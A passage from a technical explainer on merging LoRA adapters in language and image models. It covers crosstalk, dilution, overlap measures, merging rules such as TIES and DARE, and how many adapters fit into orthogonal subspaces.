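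The cross terms' share of such a loss is disputed, because averaging the factors separately also shrinks the original updates. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) gives the formula for two adapters with weights λ and 1 − λ. Averaging the complete updates scales them by those weights, whereas averaging the factors scales them by λ² and (1 − λ)². An equal mixture of two adapters therefore leaves each at a quarter of its strength instead of half, and an equal mixture of N adapters leaves each at 1/N² instead of 1/N.

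Pulici and colleagues made this mistake and at first thought that merging itself had lowered their scores. They had trained rank-8 adapters on individual Wikipedia articles with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them on questions with the article supplied in the prompt. When they merged adapters for articles from several fields, the merged adapters retained 0.82 of the separate adapters' score with four articles, but only 0.62 with 32. Dividing each summed factor by √N instead of N restores the weight of each original update to 1/N and keeps all the cross terms. With this change, 32 merged adapters retained 0.954 of the separate adapters' score, compared with 0.974 for a full-rank average of the complete updates, which has no cross terms. That was the largest loss in nine comparisons.

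Merging the factors separately seems to do more harm in image models. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that it typically lowered performance by over 10% on average. Pulici and colleagues suggest that their adapters respond to similar input directions, so a cross term may partly repeat what every adapter already does, but they did not test this. Their test also left little room for cross terms to do visible harm, because an adapter trained on an unrelated article recovered 82% of the right adapter's advantage over the base model.

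### From one layer to the next

Crosstalk in one layer changes the input of the next. If δ is the shift that reaches the next layer, the calculation there becomes

(W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)(h₁ + δ) = (W₀ + B₁A₁)h₁ + B₂A₂h₁ + (W₀ + B₁A₁)δ + B₂A₂δ

The intended output and the layer's own crosstalk are the same as before. The other two terms come from the earlier disturbance, δ. The base weights and adapter 1 both process δ like any other part of the input, so adapter 1 may behave differently even though its weights have not changed. This happens even if adapter 2 does not modify the second layer.

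The combined effect of two adapters can also differ from the sum of their separate effects, because a model contains nonlinear steps between its matrix multiplications. For example, a unit might output only the amount by which its input exceeds 1. If each of two adapters raises that input from 0 to 0.6, neither has any effect alone, but together they raise it to 1.2 and the unit outputs 0.2. In other cases, two disturbances may cancel. Testing each adapter alone therefore can't reveal everything the pair will do.

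If A₂h₁ = 0 held exactly for every token in every layer, no disturbance would ever begin, and adapter 1 would behave as it does alone. When it holds only approximately, small shifts can accumulate. Buzzega, Salami and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges*, measure this accumulation by comparing a layer's inputs before and after the layers below it have changed. They summarise the inputs for each task by their mean μ and covariance Σ, mark the values after merging with a hat, and calculate

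‖μ − μ̂‖² + tr(Σ + Σ̂ − 2(Σ̂^½ Σ Σ̂^½)^½)

The first part measures how far the average input has moved, and the second measures how much the spread of the inputs has changed. Summed over eight image-classification tasks, this shift increased sharply with depth, and more so in the larger of the models tested. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) found the same pattern in an image model that combined 20 tasks. The error relative to the single-task models grew with depth under every merging method compared, peaking at 2.08 times its starting value under one established method and at 1.65 to 1.69 times under the paper's own. Both measurements come from image models, so the rate of growth in language models could differ.

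Adding up the errors of the individual layers gives an upper bound on the total harm. *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation* (2026) proves such a bound, but notes that the layer-by-layer calculation ignores interactions between layers. If all the errors are small, the total harm is small too. A large sum is less informative, because the errors may partly cancel or fall in directions that hardly affect the answer.

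### How researchers measure overlap

Measures of interference either compare only the adapters' weights, which requires no data, or compare what the adapters do to particular activations. In the formulas below, ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers or, for a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The r columns of Q₁ are orthogonal to each other, have length 1, and span the first adapter's input subspace. Q₂ is defined the same way for the second adapter. The same calculation works for the output subspaces.

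| Measure | Formula | What it takes to reach zero |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of updates | ⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩ / (‖ΔW₁‖ ‖ΔW₂‖) | The products of matching entries add up to zero |
| Size of the product of updates | ‖ΔW₁ᵀΔW₂‖ | The output subspaces are orthogonal |
| Subspace overlap | ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / r | The input subspaces are orthogonal |
| Cosine similarity of outputs | (B₁A₁h)ᵀ(B₂A₂h) / (‖B₁A₁h‖ ‖B₂A₂h‖) | The two outputs are at right angles for this activation |
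| Relative crosstalk | ‖B₂A₂h₁‖ / ‖B₁A₁h₁‖ | Adapter 2 adds nothing to h₁ |

Subspace overlap is the average squared cosine of the principal angles between two subspaces, (1/r) Σₖ cos²θₖ. The first principal angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among the directions orthogonal to that first pair, and so on up to θᵣ. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂. Two rank-2 adapters that share one input direction and are otherwise orthogonal have angles of 0° and 90°, so their overlap is 0.5.

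A low overlap score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because random subspaces in a large space are already nearly orthogonal. Their expected overlap is r/d, or about 0.004 for rank 16 in 4,096 dimensions. Trained adapters can overlap much more than random ones. *LILAC* (2026) reports a mean overlap of 0.106 between image-model adapters for different people, compared with 0.020 for random adapters of the same size.

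A cosine similarity near zero between two adapters' updates doesn't show that the adapters have learned different things, because it can result from their random starting values. Pulici and colleagues compared 11,175 pairs of Wikipedia adapters and found an average similarity of 0.0066, with every pair between 0.004 and 0.013. They calculate that even two adapters trained with identical gradients, which determine how training changes the weights, would have a similarity of only about 0.0018 if their input factors started from different random numbers.

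Measures based on activations are closer to what the model does, though their meaning also depends on the formula. *LoRA on the Go* counts how many pairs among its 20 selected adapters have outputs with a negative cosine similarity, which means the outputs point in partly opposite directions. This count can detect the cancellation in the second row of the worked example, but it would miss the first row, where the outputs are at right angles and adapter 2 still changes the result.

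### A small test on GPT-2

In *Efficient Modular Learning through Naive LoRA Summation*, Cao, Truong and Lizarraga (2025) tested whether the similarity of two updates predicts how well their sum works. They trained rank-4 adapters for GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) on questions and answers about mathematics, medicine and finance. For each pair of subjects, they compared the sum of the two adapters with a single adapter trained on both datasets. They measured performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Their similarity score for each pair was the root mean square of the cosines across the 36 adapted matrices, √((1/36) Σ cos²θ), where θ is the angle between the two updates to a matrix.

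| Pair | Similarity of updates | Perplexity, trained together | Perplexity, summed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and medicine | 0.0514 | 482.87 | 438.94 | −9.10% |
| Mathematics and finance | 0.0583 | 93.83 | 98.09 | +4.54% |
| Finance and medicine | 0.0708 | 205.62 | 262.29 | +27.56% |

The more similar the updates were, the worse their sum performed relative to joint training, and the three points lie almost on a straight line. For mathematics and medicine, nearly all of the similarity came from the feed-forward network, where cosines ranged from 0.044 to 0.128, while none in the attention matrices exceeded 0.024. Cao and colleagues suggest that the shared question-and-answer format may be partly responsible.

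The paper acknowledges that three pairs are too few to establish a relationship, and the relationship did not hold when an adapter trained on two subjects was added to an adapter for the third. The three possible combinations had similarities of 0.0714, 0.0824 and 0.0872 and raised perplexity by 86.60%, 51.94% and 103.76% respectively, so the middle similarity had the smallest increase. Adding the three single-subject adapters raised perplexity by 49.67%. These percentages are relative to joint training, not to each adapter used alone, so they do not measure interference directly. A sum can beat joint training even if each adapter has lost some of its own skill.

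Pulici and colleagues ran a larger test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although they sorted adapters by the similarity of their training articles instead of their weights. They merged 200 pairs of adapters and divided the pairs into four groups, from most to least similar. Accuracy changed by −0.011, −0.007, +0.001 and −0.016, in that order, with no steady trend.

*Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) studied continual learning, in which a model learns tasks one after another, and found more forgetting when the tasks' subspaces were further apart. The paper attributes this to the more diverse tasks in its experiments also being easier to forget. If so, the angle between two subspaces partly reflects how different the tasks are, and its correlation with performance does not show what would happen if training changed the angle but the tasks stayed the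 same.

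## How quickly does performance fall as more adapters are merged?

Merging even two adapters can lower performance, although merging dozens sometimes lowers it very little. How quickly performance falls depends on how the operator scales the merged update, what the adapters have in common, and how well each adapter worked before the merge.

### Dilution and crosstalk

Suppose an operator adds N adapters to the base weights, each multiplied by the same coefficient λ. For an activation hᵢ from adapter i's task, the adapters together add

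λBᵢAᵢhᵢ + λ Σⱼ≠ᵢ BⱼAⱼhᵢ

to the layer's output. The first term is adapter i's own contribution, and the second is the crosstalk from the other N − 1 adapters. Averaging, with λ at 1/N, weakens adapter i's own contribution. This loss of strength is dilution. Summing, with λ at 1, preserves the contribution in full but also admits all the crosstalk at full strength.

The crosstalk terms may partly cancel. If each has length c, and the average cosine similarity between two of them is ρ, their combined length is

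c √((N − 1)(1 + (N − 2)ρ))

The crosstalk grows as √(N − 1) if the terms point in unrelated directions (ρ ≈ 0), and as N − 1 if they all point the same way (ρ = 1). The table applies these rates to an invented case in which adapter i's own contribution at full strength has length 1 and each crosstalk term has length 0.2.

| Adapters | Own contribution when averaged | Summed crosstalk, ρ = 0 | Summed crosstalk, ρ = 0.1 | Summed crosstalk, ρ = 1 |
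|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 26 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.84 | 5.00 |
| 101 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 6.60 | 20.00 |

Crosstalk equals adapter i's own contribution at 26 adapters if the directions are unrelated, but at only 6 if they are aligned. Slight alignment has little effect with few adapters, but the effect grows with their number. At 101 adapters, a ρ of only 0.1 more than triples the crosstalk.

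Dilution moves the merged model back towards the base model, so at worst adapter i has no effect. Crosstalk changes the output in ways that neither the base model nor adapter i would, so the score can fall below the base model's. Reducing λ weakens crosstalk but increases dilution, because it also shrinks adapter i's contribution.

If each adapter's update consists of a part that all the adapters share and a part of its own, averaging N updates keeps the shared part at full strength but shrinks each separate part to 1/N of its original size. A hundred adapters that all learned to answer briefly could therefore still produce brief answers after averaging, even if each one's specialized knowledge had almost disappeared.

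### Adapters that store facts

Facts are a severe test of merging because each fact is usually stored in only one adapter. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a separate adapter on each of 15 recent machine-learning papers, for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They wrote 450 questions about the papers and had another language model grade the answers.

One experiment isolated the effect of merging by taking questions from N papers and merging exactly the N adapters trained on those papers. The merged set always contained the adapter a question needed, so choosing the wrong adapter could not explain a drop in score. The score was highest with one adapter and fell with each adapter added, up to five.

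They merged with TIES, which works in three steps:

1. Trim: in each update, keep the entries furthest from zero and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign: at each position in the matrix, add up the positive entries and the negative entries separately, and choose the sign with the larger total.
3. Merge: average only the entries that have the chosen sign.

For example, suppose three adapters have the entries 0.5, 0.3 and −0.6 at one position, and all three survive the trimming. The positive entries outweigh the negative one, 0.8 to 0.6, so TIES keeps the positive sign and averages 0.5 and 0.3 to get 0.4. A plain average of all three would be about 0.07. TIES therefore reduces dilution as well as conflict, but it discards the third adapter's entry.

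Back and colleagues compared TIES with other merging rules in a more realistic test, where a search system picked the three adapters whose papers best matched the question. Summing the three updates gave by far the lowest score. Multiplying each factor by 1/√3, which turns the sum into an exact average, raised the score to about the level of averaging the factors separately. TIES did slightly better than both. In this test, adding the three updates at full strength did much more harm than cutting each to a third.

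DARE, another rule in the comparison, deletes a random fraction p of each update's entries and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps each entry's expected value the same. The idea is that fine-tuning produces many redundant entries, and sparser updates overlap less often. DARE did worse than TIES and plain averaging in this comparison, probably because some of the deleted entries helped store facts.

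By contrast, when Pulici and colleagues averaged 32 of their Wikipedia adapters, the score fell by less than 3% relative to using the adapters separately. Those adapters mainly had to help the model use an article already in the prompt, a skill all 32 could share, whereas Back and colleagues' adapters had to supply the facts from memory.

Even with facts, merging adapters can be better than using one when the right one is unknown. In a test on long articles, Back and colleagues trained one adapter per passage and selected adapters by text similarity. Merging the top three matches instead of using only the best raised accuracy from 37.83% to 42.42% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 39.46% to 46.26% on Qwen3-8B. The better chance of including a relevant passage outweighed the loss from merging.

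### Four public adapters on Llama

*Audit Before You Merge* tracked the four-adapter Llama merge mentioned earlier one adapter at a time. The adapters, from a public library, covered mathematics, programming, general language tasks and medicine. The tests were GSM8K, HumanEval (short programming problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics).

| Merging rule | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
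| Base model, no adapters | 0.707 | 0.628 | 0.154 |
| Plain sum | 0.603 | 0.445 | 0.142 |
| DARE, p = 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.144 |
| MagMax | 0.685 | 0.524 | 0.168 |
| TIES, keeping half the entries | 0.712 | 0.543 | 0.172 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.5 | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.170 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.3 | 0.675 | 0.598 | 0.174 |

The standard error is about 0.013 on GSM8K, 0.039 on HumanEval and 0.016 on MATH-500, so most of the differences between the better rules could be due to chance. The plain sum's losses on GSM8K and HumanEval are too large to be explained by chance.

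Task arithmetic, which multiplies the sum of the updates by λ, is the simplest remedy. With λ at 0.5, it recovered nearly all of the loss on GSM8K and about two thirds of the loss on HumanEval. TIES recovered similar amounts. MagMax, which keeps only the entry furthest from zero at each position, recovered somewhat less. DARE stayed close to the plain sum, which is consistent with its formula, since rescaling the surviving entries makes the expected merged update equal to that sum.

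A later run recorded GSM8K accuracy after each adapter joined the merge:

| Merging rule | Programming | + mathematics | + general language | + medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.685 | 0.651 | 0.629 | 0.615 |
| DARE | 0.704 | 0.647 | 0.624 | 0.580 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.5 | 0.683 | 0.707 | 0.688 | 0.701 |
| TIES | 0.691 | 0.713 | 0.692 | 0.719 |

With the plain sum, accuracy fell at every step. The paper describes this as a sign of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities as a model learns new ones, but the adapters' separate effects account for almost all of the fall. Used alone, the programming adapter changed GSM8K accuracy by −2.2 percentage points, the mathematics adapter by −4.7, the general-language adapter by −5.3 and the medical adapter by +1.6, for a total of −10.6. The four adapters together lowered accuracy by about 10.4 points in the main experiment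 and 9.2 in the later run. Changes in accuracy need not add up this closely, and each figure is uncertain by more than a point, but there is little evidence here that the adapters did more harm on GSM8K together than the sum of their separate effects.

HumanEval may be different. The programming adapter alone lowered the score by 3.0 points, while the plain sum lowered it by 18.3. The other three adapters have no separate HumanEval scores, so the remaining loss could come from interference or from their individual effects.

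The experiment also provides little evidence about whether adapters keep their own skills, because these adapters had few measurable skills before merging. The mathematics adapter raised the MATH-500 score by one point, which is less than the standard error, and the programming adapter lowered the programming score. Recovery to the base model's level therefore shows only that the merge stopped damaging the base model.

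### Defective adapters

Some of the damage attributed to merging can come from adapters that were unsuitable in the first place. The larger GSM8K loss of 21.7 points mentioned earlier came from a set in which two defective adapters replaced the programming and medical ones. To find the cause, *Audit Before You Merge* added each defective adapter separately to the sound four:

| Adapters in the plain sum | GSM8K | HumanEval |
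|---|---|---|
| Four sound adapters | 0.615 | 0.476 |
| Plus an adapter with almost no update | 0.612 | 0.476 |
| Plus an adapter trained for Llama-3 | 0.381 | 0.409 |
| Plus both | 0.367 | 0.427 |

The first defective adapter had almost no effect because its update was close to zero. The second caused almost all of the extra damage. It was trained for Llama-3, a slightly different base model, although its public page described it as compatible with Llama-3.1. Its update was also nearly three times as large as the mathematics adapter's, which was by far the largest of the other four, so the experiment does not show how much of the harm came from the wrong base model and how much from the size of the update.

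Replacing defective adapters improved performance more than using a more sophisticated merging rule. One variant projected each new update onto directions orthogonal to the outputs of the earlier ones before adding it. This raised the GSM8K score of the four sound adapters from 0.615 to 0.635. Replacing the two defective adapters with sound ones raised the score by 12.4 points under the plain sum and 11.1 under the orthogonal version.

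Such mistakes may be common. In a sample of 80 adapters found by searching the same public library for two base models, only six matched the intended base model exactly and had an update of meaningful size. Many of the others would work on the model they were made for, but an operator who trusted the search results could easily add them to the wrong one.

### Sixteen adapters in an image model

The largest merge with a separate score for every adapter's task comes from vision. In *Compress then Merge*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) used CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text. They trained a rank-16 adapter on each of 16 datasets of images, such as cars, satellite photographs and handwritten digits, then merged the adapters into one of the same rank.

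The usual way to produce a merged adapter of fixed rank is to merge the complete updates first and then keep only the r strongest directions of the result. He and colleagues argue that adapters with large updates can take up most of those directions and crowd out tasks with smaller updates. Their own method chooses the directions before merging:

1. Rescale copies of the updates so that large ones do not dominate the choice of directions.
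2. Find r output directions, U, and r input directions, V, that together reproduce all the rescaled updates as closely as possible.
3. Express each original update ΔWᵢ in these directions as a small r by r matrix, Oᵢ = UᵀΔWᵢV.
4. Merge the small matrices with an existing rule such as TIES, or with DARE followed by TIES.
5. Convert the result O back into an adapter, ΔW = UOVᵀ, which has rank r at most.

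Each score below is a percentage of the accuracy that the dataset's own adapter achieved. The third row uses compress-then-merge with DARE and TIES, which gave the highest score of any single rank-16 adapter on the full set. For the base model and the 16-adapter merge, the averages over the first eight datasets are calculated from the paper's individual scores.

| Model | First 8 datasets | All 16 datasets |
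|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.5 | 71.8 |
| 8 adapters merged | 70.7 | – |
| 16 adapters merged | 62.4 | 73.1 |

With all 16 adapters, the merged model was only 1.3 points better than the base model. The averages understate how much the larger merge lost, because the base model was already good at most of the added datasets. On the first eight datasets, merging eight adapters gained 10.2 points over the base model, while merging 16 gained only 1.8. This looks like dilution, since the scores fell almost to the base model's level but not below it.

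The number of adapters may not explain all of that loss. He and colleagues searched for the best scale again with the larger collection, and this search may have favoured a smaller update because it also had to preserve good base performance on the added datasets. The rank limit mattered too. Sixteen rank-16 adapters can use up to 256 directions, but the merged adapter had only 16. The best method without that limit was Iso-C, which adds the updates and then makes the directions of the result equally strong. It scored 78.0, and reducing its output to rank 16 lowered the score to 72.5.

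Compress-then-merge helped more with eight adapters than with 16. With eight, it scored 69.8 using TIES, while the best version that applied TIES first and compressed afterwards scored 65.3. With 16, the scores were 73.1 and 72.2.

Losses were much smaller in He and colleagues' language experiment, which merged six adapters for Llama-3-8B, all trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Plain TIES followed by compression retained 90.7% of the separate adapters' accuracy on average, while compress-then-merge retained 94.2% with TIES and 95.6% with DARE and TIES. On one dataset, plain TIES retained only 74.0%, compared with 94.2% for the best version of compress-then-merge. The six tasks were unusually easy to combine because they were closely related and each dataset kept its own final classification step outside the merge, so the merged adapter did not have to identify which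 kind of answer a dataset required.

### Grouping similar adapters first

If unrelated adapters dilute one another, it may help to combine similar parts first. To do this, Zhao and colleagues' LoRA-LEGO method splits each adapter into r rank-1 units, each consisting of one row of A and the matching column of B. It then clusters similar units from all the adapters into k groups and averages each group to form one unit of a merged adapter with rank k.

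Averaging still shrinks the units. The average of two length-1 units at right angles has length 0.71, and two opposite ones cancel completely. Zhao and colleagues therefore rescale each group's average to the typical length of its members. They also adjust the strength of the whole adapter, because they found that its outputs vary more as k increases.

The method avoids the fault in Zhao and colleagues' reordering experiment, described earlier, of averaging unrelated rows just because they share a position. However, whether two units look similar depends partly on arbitrary details of training. Reversing the sign of both a row of A and the matching column of B leaves the update unchanged, but the clustering algorithm treats the original and reversed units as opposites.

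Zhao and colleagues report that LoRA-LEGO outperforms existing methods, but He and colleagues' comparisons are less favourable. On five varied language tasks with Llama-2-7B, LoRA-LEGO retained 91.9% of the separate adapters' performance, compared with 90.7% for plain TIES and 96.5% for compress-then-merge. On the six sentence-judgement tasks, it retained 86.8%, less than plain TIES.

Su and colleagues grouped the training examples instead of the finished adapters. They converted each example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sorted them into ten clusters by these numbers, and trained one adapter per cluster. They then compared the average of these ten adapters with the average of 256 adapters trained on separate tasks. The scores are averages over ten tests that were not among the training tasks.

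| Model | Phi-3 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.6 | 59.5 |
| One adapter trained on everything | 65.4 | 63.1 |
| 256 task adapters, averaged | 67.2 | 61.9 |
| 10 cluster adapters, averaged | 68.9 | 64.9 |

Even the average of 256 adapters beat the base model, although the part unique to each adapter had almost vanished. This fits the idea that averaging preserves what adapters share, which here may be a general ability to follow instructions. The result does not show that the merged model kept 256 separate skills, because the tests did not measure those skills.

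The ten cluster adapters did better than the 256 task adapters, but there were fewer of them, and each was trained on more examples, which resembled one another, so the comparison cannot show how much the grouping itself contributed. On Phi-3, accuracy rose from 65.4 with one cluster to 68.9 with ten and then levelled off. Merging more adapters can therefore help when a fixed body of training data is divided among them.

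Su and colleagues then tried to remove the remaining redundancy. They stacked the ten updates and approximated them with a limited number of shared components, each with one input direction, one output direction and a separate weight for every adapter. Adding each component's weights across the adapters gives the merged update. If the approximation were exact, the merged update would equal the sum of the ten updates, so any benefit must come from what the approximation leaves out. The benefit was only 0.2 points on Phi-3 and 0.1 on Mistral-7B.

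### Why no general threshold follows

How performance changes with the number of adapters also depends on the scale λ. He and colleagues tried scales from 0 to 4 for every method. When they applied TIES to the complete updates, the best scale was 0.325 for the eight image adapters and 0.725 for the six language adapters. For Iso-C without the rank limit, the best scales were 0.875 and 2.575. In the four-adapter Llama merge, GSM8K performance was better at 0.5 than at 0.3, while HumanEval performance was slightly better at 0.3. If researchers keep λ fixed as they add adapters, some of the decline may occur because the scale no longer suits the collection. If they choose a new λ each time, the result depends on which test they use to choose it.

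The effect of merging also depends on the tasks, and adding a second adapter can improve performance. Su and colleagues merged a mathematics adapter with a programming adapter and tested the result on problems that the model had to solve by writing a short program. Accuracy was 4.3% for the base model, 11.8% with the mathematics adapter, 8.0% with the programming adapter and 13.0% with the average of the two. The problems required both skills, so the gain from having both outweighed the dilution. Merging should reduce performance when two adapters push the same answer in opposite directions. Averaging the utilitarian and deontological adapters from the earlier example would cancel the opposing parts of their updates and leave an answer closer to the base model's.

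The apparent loss also depends on what the merged model is compared with. *Audit Before You Merge* repeated its merge on Mistral-7B with two adapters. On GSM8K, the base model scored 0.498, the mathematics adapter alone 0.527, and a general-language adapter alone 0.365. Adding the two adapters together gave a score of 0.447, which is 5.1 points worse than the base model and 8.0 points worse than the mathematics adapter, but 8.2 points better than the general-language adapter.

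The size of an adapter's update doesn't predict how much it will lower accuracy. In the four-adapter Llama merge, the mathematics adapter's update was more than 15 times as large as the general-language adapter's, but each lowered GSM8K accuracy by about five points when used alone. In a search over separate coefficients for each adapter, the best result on a sample of GSM8K problems came from subtracting half of the mathematics adapter and adding the other three in full. On the complete test, this combination scored 0.672, which was better than the plain sum but worse than halving all four.

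## How many adapters fit into separate subspaces?

In a space of d dimensions, at most d/r r-dimensional subspaces can all be orthogonal to one another. For rank-16 adapters and 4,096-dimensional activations, the limit is 256. Many more fit if small overlaps are acceptable, but trained adapters can overlap more than chance would predict. Even adapters in separate subspaces can interfere with one another.

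### The exact limit

Suppose N adapters of rank r have mutually orthogonal input subspaces. Each subspace contains r directions at right angles to one another, and these are also at right angles to the directions in every other subspace. Together the adapters therefore use Nr mutually orthogonal directions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d of them, so

Nr ≤ d, which means N ≤ d/r

Giving each adapter its own block of r coordinates reaches this limit, rounded down if d/r is not a whole number. If the adapters have different ranks, the ranks must add up to no more than d. For d = 4,096, the limits are:

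| Rank | Most adapters in orthogonal subspaces |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 512 |
| 16 | 256 |
| 64 | 64 |

The same argument applies to output subspaces, with d as the width of the output. Many weight matrices have different input and output widths, so the limit depends on which side has to be orthogonal. These are the limits for rank-16 adapters on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Weight matrix | Input width | Output width | Limit on the input side | Limit on the output side |
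|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, attention output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 256 | 256 |
| Key, value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 | 64 |
| Feed-forward, expanding | 4,096 | 14,336 | 256 | 896 |
| Feed-forward, contracting | 14,336 | 4,096 | 896 | 256 |

If adapters cover all these matrices and must write in orthogonal directions in each one, the key and value matrices limit the collection to 64 adapters. Leaving those two matrices unadapted raises the limit to 256.

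In an image model, *LILAC* tested a method that assigns each adapter its own block of output directions. With eight adapters and a narrowest output of 3,072 dimensions, each adapter could have a rank of at most 384.

Far more adapters fit if their updates only need inner products of zero with each other. As shown earlier, orthogonality on either the input or the output side is enough. Dividing the input and the output into 256 blocks each gives 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs of blocks, and any two pairs differ on at least one side, so that many rank-16 updates can meet this condition. However, adapters with the same input block respond to the same activations, and adapters with the same output block can cancel each other.

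### Nearly orthogonal subspaces

Random subspaces come close to exact orthogonality without any planning. A random rank-r subspace of d dimensions captures on average r/d of any activation's squared length, and two such subspaces have an expected overlap of r/d, which is 0.0039 for rank 16 in 4,096 dimensions.

With 256 random adapters, each adapter's overlaps with the other 255 add up to 255 × 0.0039, or about 1. The total reaches 1 at almost the same number of adapters as the exact limit because both depend on the ratio of the summed ranks, Nr, to the available dimensions, d.

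Choosing the subspaces deliberately can reduce the total overlap only so far. N subspaces of rank r cover each of the d dimensions Nr/d times on average. Even if the coverage is uniform, each adapter covers its own subspace only once, and the rest of the coverage there is overlap with other adapters. The average total overlap therefore cannot be lower than Nr/d − 1, or zero if that is negative. For random subspaces, it is (N − 1)r/d.

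| Rank-16 adapters in 4,096 dimensions | Total overlap per adapter, random | Lowest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 512 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 4.00 | 3 |

Arranging the adapters' subspaces carefully reduces their overlap by at most about 1. This can remove all the overlap when the adapters are few enough to fit into separate subspaces, but it removes only a quarter with a thousand adapters.

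Suppose, for simplicity, that an activation lies entirely in adapter i's input subspace, and that every adapter amplifies the part of the activation in its own input subspace by the same factor. Another random adapter's output is then typically √0.0039, or 0.0625, times as long as adapter i's. It takes 256 other adapters to produce crosstalk as large as adapter i's own output if their outputs point in unrelated directions, but only 16 if they all point the same way.

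High-dimensional spaces contain many nearly orthogonal directions because the cosine between two random directions is usually close to zero. In 4,096 dimensions, this cosine is a sum of 4,096 small positive and negative products that mostly cancel. Its typical size is 1/64, which corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees. The probability that its absolute value exceeds ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2), where d is the number of dimensions, or about 2.6 in a billion for ε = 0.1. A set of 20,000 random directions, almost five times the number of dimensions, will therefore probably contain no pair whose cosine exceeds 0.1 in absolute value. If cosines up to 0.2 are allowed, the set can contain more than 10¹⁷ directions.

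But small overlaps add up when 20,000 rank-1 adapters are all active. Two adapters overlap by only 1/4,096 on average, so one adapter's overlaps with the other 19,999 total 4.9. Under the same simplifying assumptions, the crosstalk would be more than twice as long as the adapter's own contribution. With only ten adapters active, the total overlap would be about 0.002.

Zhang and colleagues froze each input factor at random values and relied on the factors being nearly orthogonal. Their largest merge combined four rank-32 adapters, whose expected total overlap in 4,096 dimensions is only 0.023. The merge's success therefore doesn't show how well the approach would work when adapters fill more of the space.

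Overlap can build up even when training discourages it. O-LoRA, a method for continual learning, penalises overlap between a new adapter's input directions and those of earlier adapters. *Beyond Endpoint Scores* (2026) tracked the remaining overlap while a model learned monthly batches of facts. The squared size of the product of the new and earlier input factors rose almost in a straight line, from 0.0020 in the second month to 0.0476 in the 23rd. It jumped to 0.2017 in the 24th month, but that batch had fewer training examples, so the paper reports it separately. These numbers depend on the size of the factors as well as the angles between them, so they can't be compared with the 0-to-1 overlap score. According to the paper, the trend might also depend on the training settings.

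### Do trained adapters spread out?

Treating the subspaces of trained adapters as random is an assumption. *LoRASpace* (2026) tested this assumption by estimating how many dimensions two existing collections of language-model adapters occupy.

The first collection had 48 rank-8 adapters for Llama-2-7B, trained on tasks such as translation, reading comprehension and sentiment recognition. At every collection size from 2 to 48, the adapters spanned at least 94% of the dimensions their ranks allowed, so they were nearly orthogonal. But all 48 together could span at most 384 dimensions, less than a tenth of the 4,096 available.

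The second collection was much more crowded. It had 196 rank-16 adapters for FLAN-T5-Large, a smaller model with layers 1,024 wide, so the exact limit was 64. Each new adapter added about 11 dimensions below that limit and about one above it. Together, the adapters occupied 810 dimensions, or 79% of the width.

*LoRASpace* describes the 214 unused dimensions as room for more adapters, and they could hold 13 more rank-16 adapters, each orthogonal to all earlier ones. But under ordinary training, new adapters mostly reused directions that others already occupied, so an operator would have to constrain training to fill the remaining dimensions. The measurement does not show how much the 196 adapters would interfere with one another if they were active together.

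Adapters for similar purposes may overlap more. In *LILAC*'s image-model measurement, adapters for different people had an average overlap of 0.106, compared with 0.020 for random adapters of the same size. If further adapters overlapped to the same degree, an adapter's total overlap would reach 1 in a collection of about ten, compared with about 51 for random adapters. The measured adapters have rank 64, and random subspaces of that rank would overlap this much in a space of about 600 dimensions, but the model's layers are at least 3,072 wide.

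All these adapters were for faces, which an image model may represent in relatively few directions. The figure is therefore not an estimate for language models, but it shows that trained adapters can use far fewer dimensions than are available.

### The shared-subspace hypothesis

Some researchers argue that adapters for one base model lie mostly in a small common subspace, regardless of task. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest version of this claim. It analyses over 1,200 models, including 500 rank-16 adapters for Mistral-7B, each trained on a different language task.

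For each layer, they stacked the matching factors of all 500 adapters, subtracted an average, and found that 16 or fewer directions accounted for most of the remaining variation. They rebuilt individual adapters from the main shared directions alone, and these performed well, including on tasks not used to find the directions. Adapters rebuilt from the leftover directions did far worse. Storing the shared directions and a few coefficients per adapter took 19 times less memory than storing all 500 adapters.

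Kaushik and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a finite sample of models is enough to estimate a shared subspace. They stress that the theorem does not prove that real networks have a small shared subspace, so their evidence for that claim comes from their measurements.

A commenter on Hacker News (2025) argued that the paper overstates how universal its findings are. In the commenter's view, image networks built from local filters converge because their design leaves them few alternatives, and the transformer results depend on fine-tuned models that share a starting point. This is a serious objection to a claim about neural networks in general, but it matters less here because adapters for one base model share a starting point by definition.

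An earlier study of the same family of adapters suggests that the shared subspace has to grow with the collection. Brüel Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Compress then Serve*, trained 1,000 rank-16 adapters for Mistral-7B, from which the 500 came. They approximated each update as

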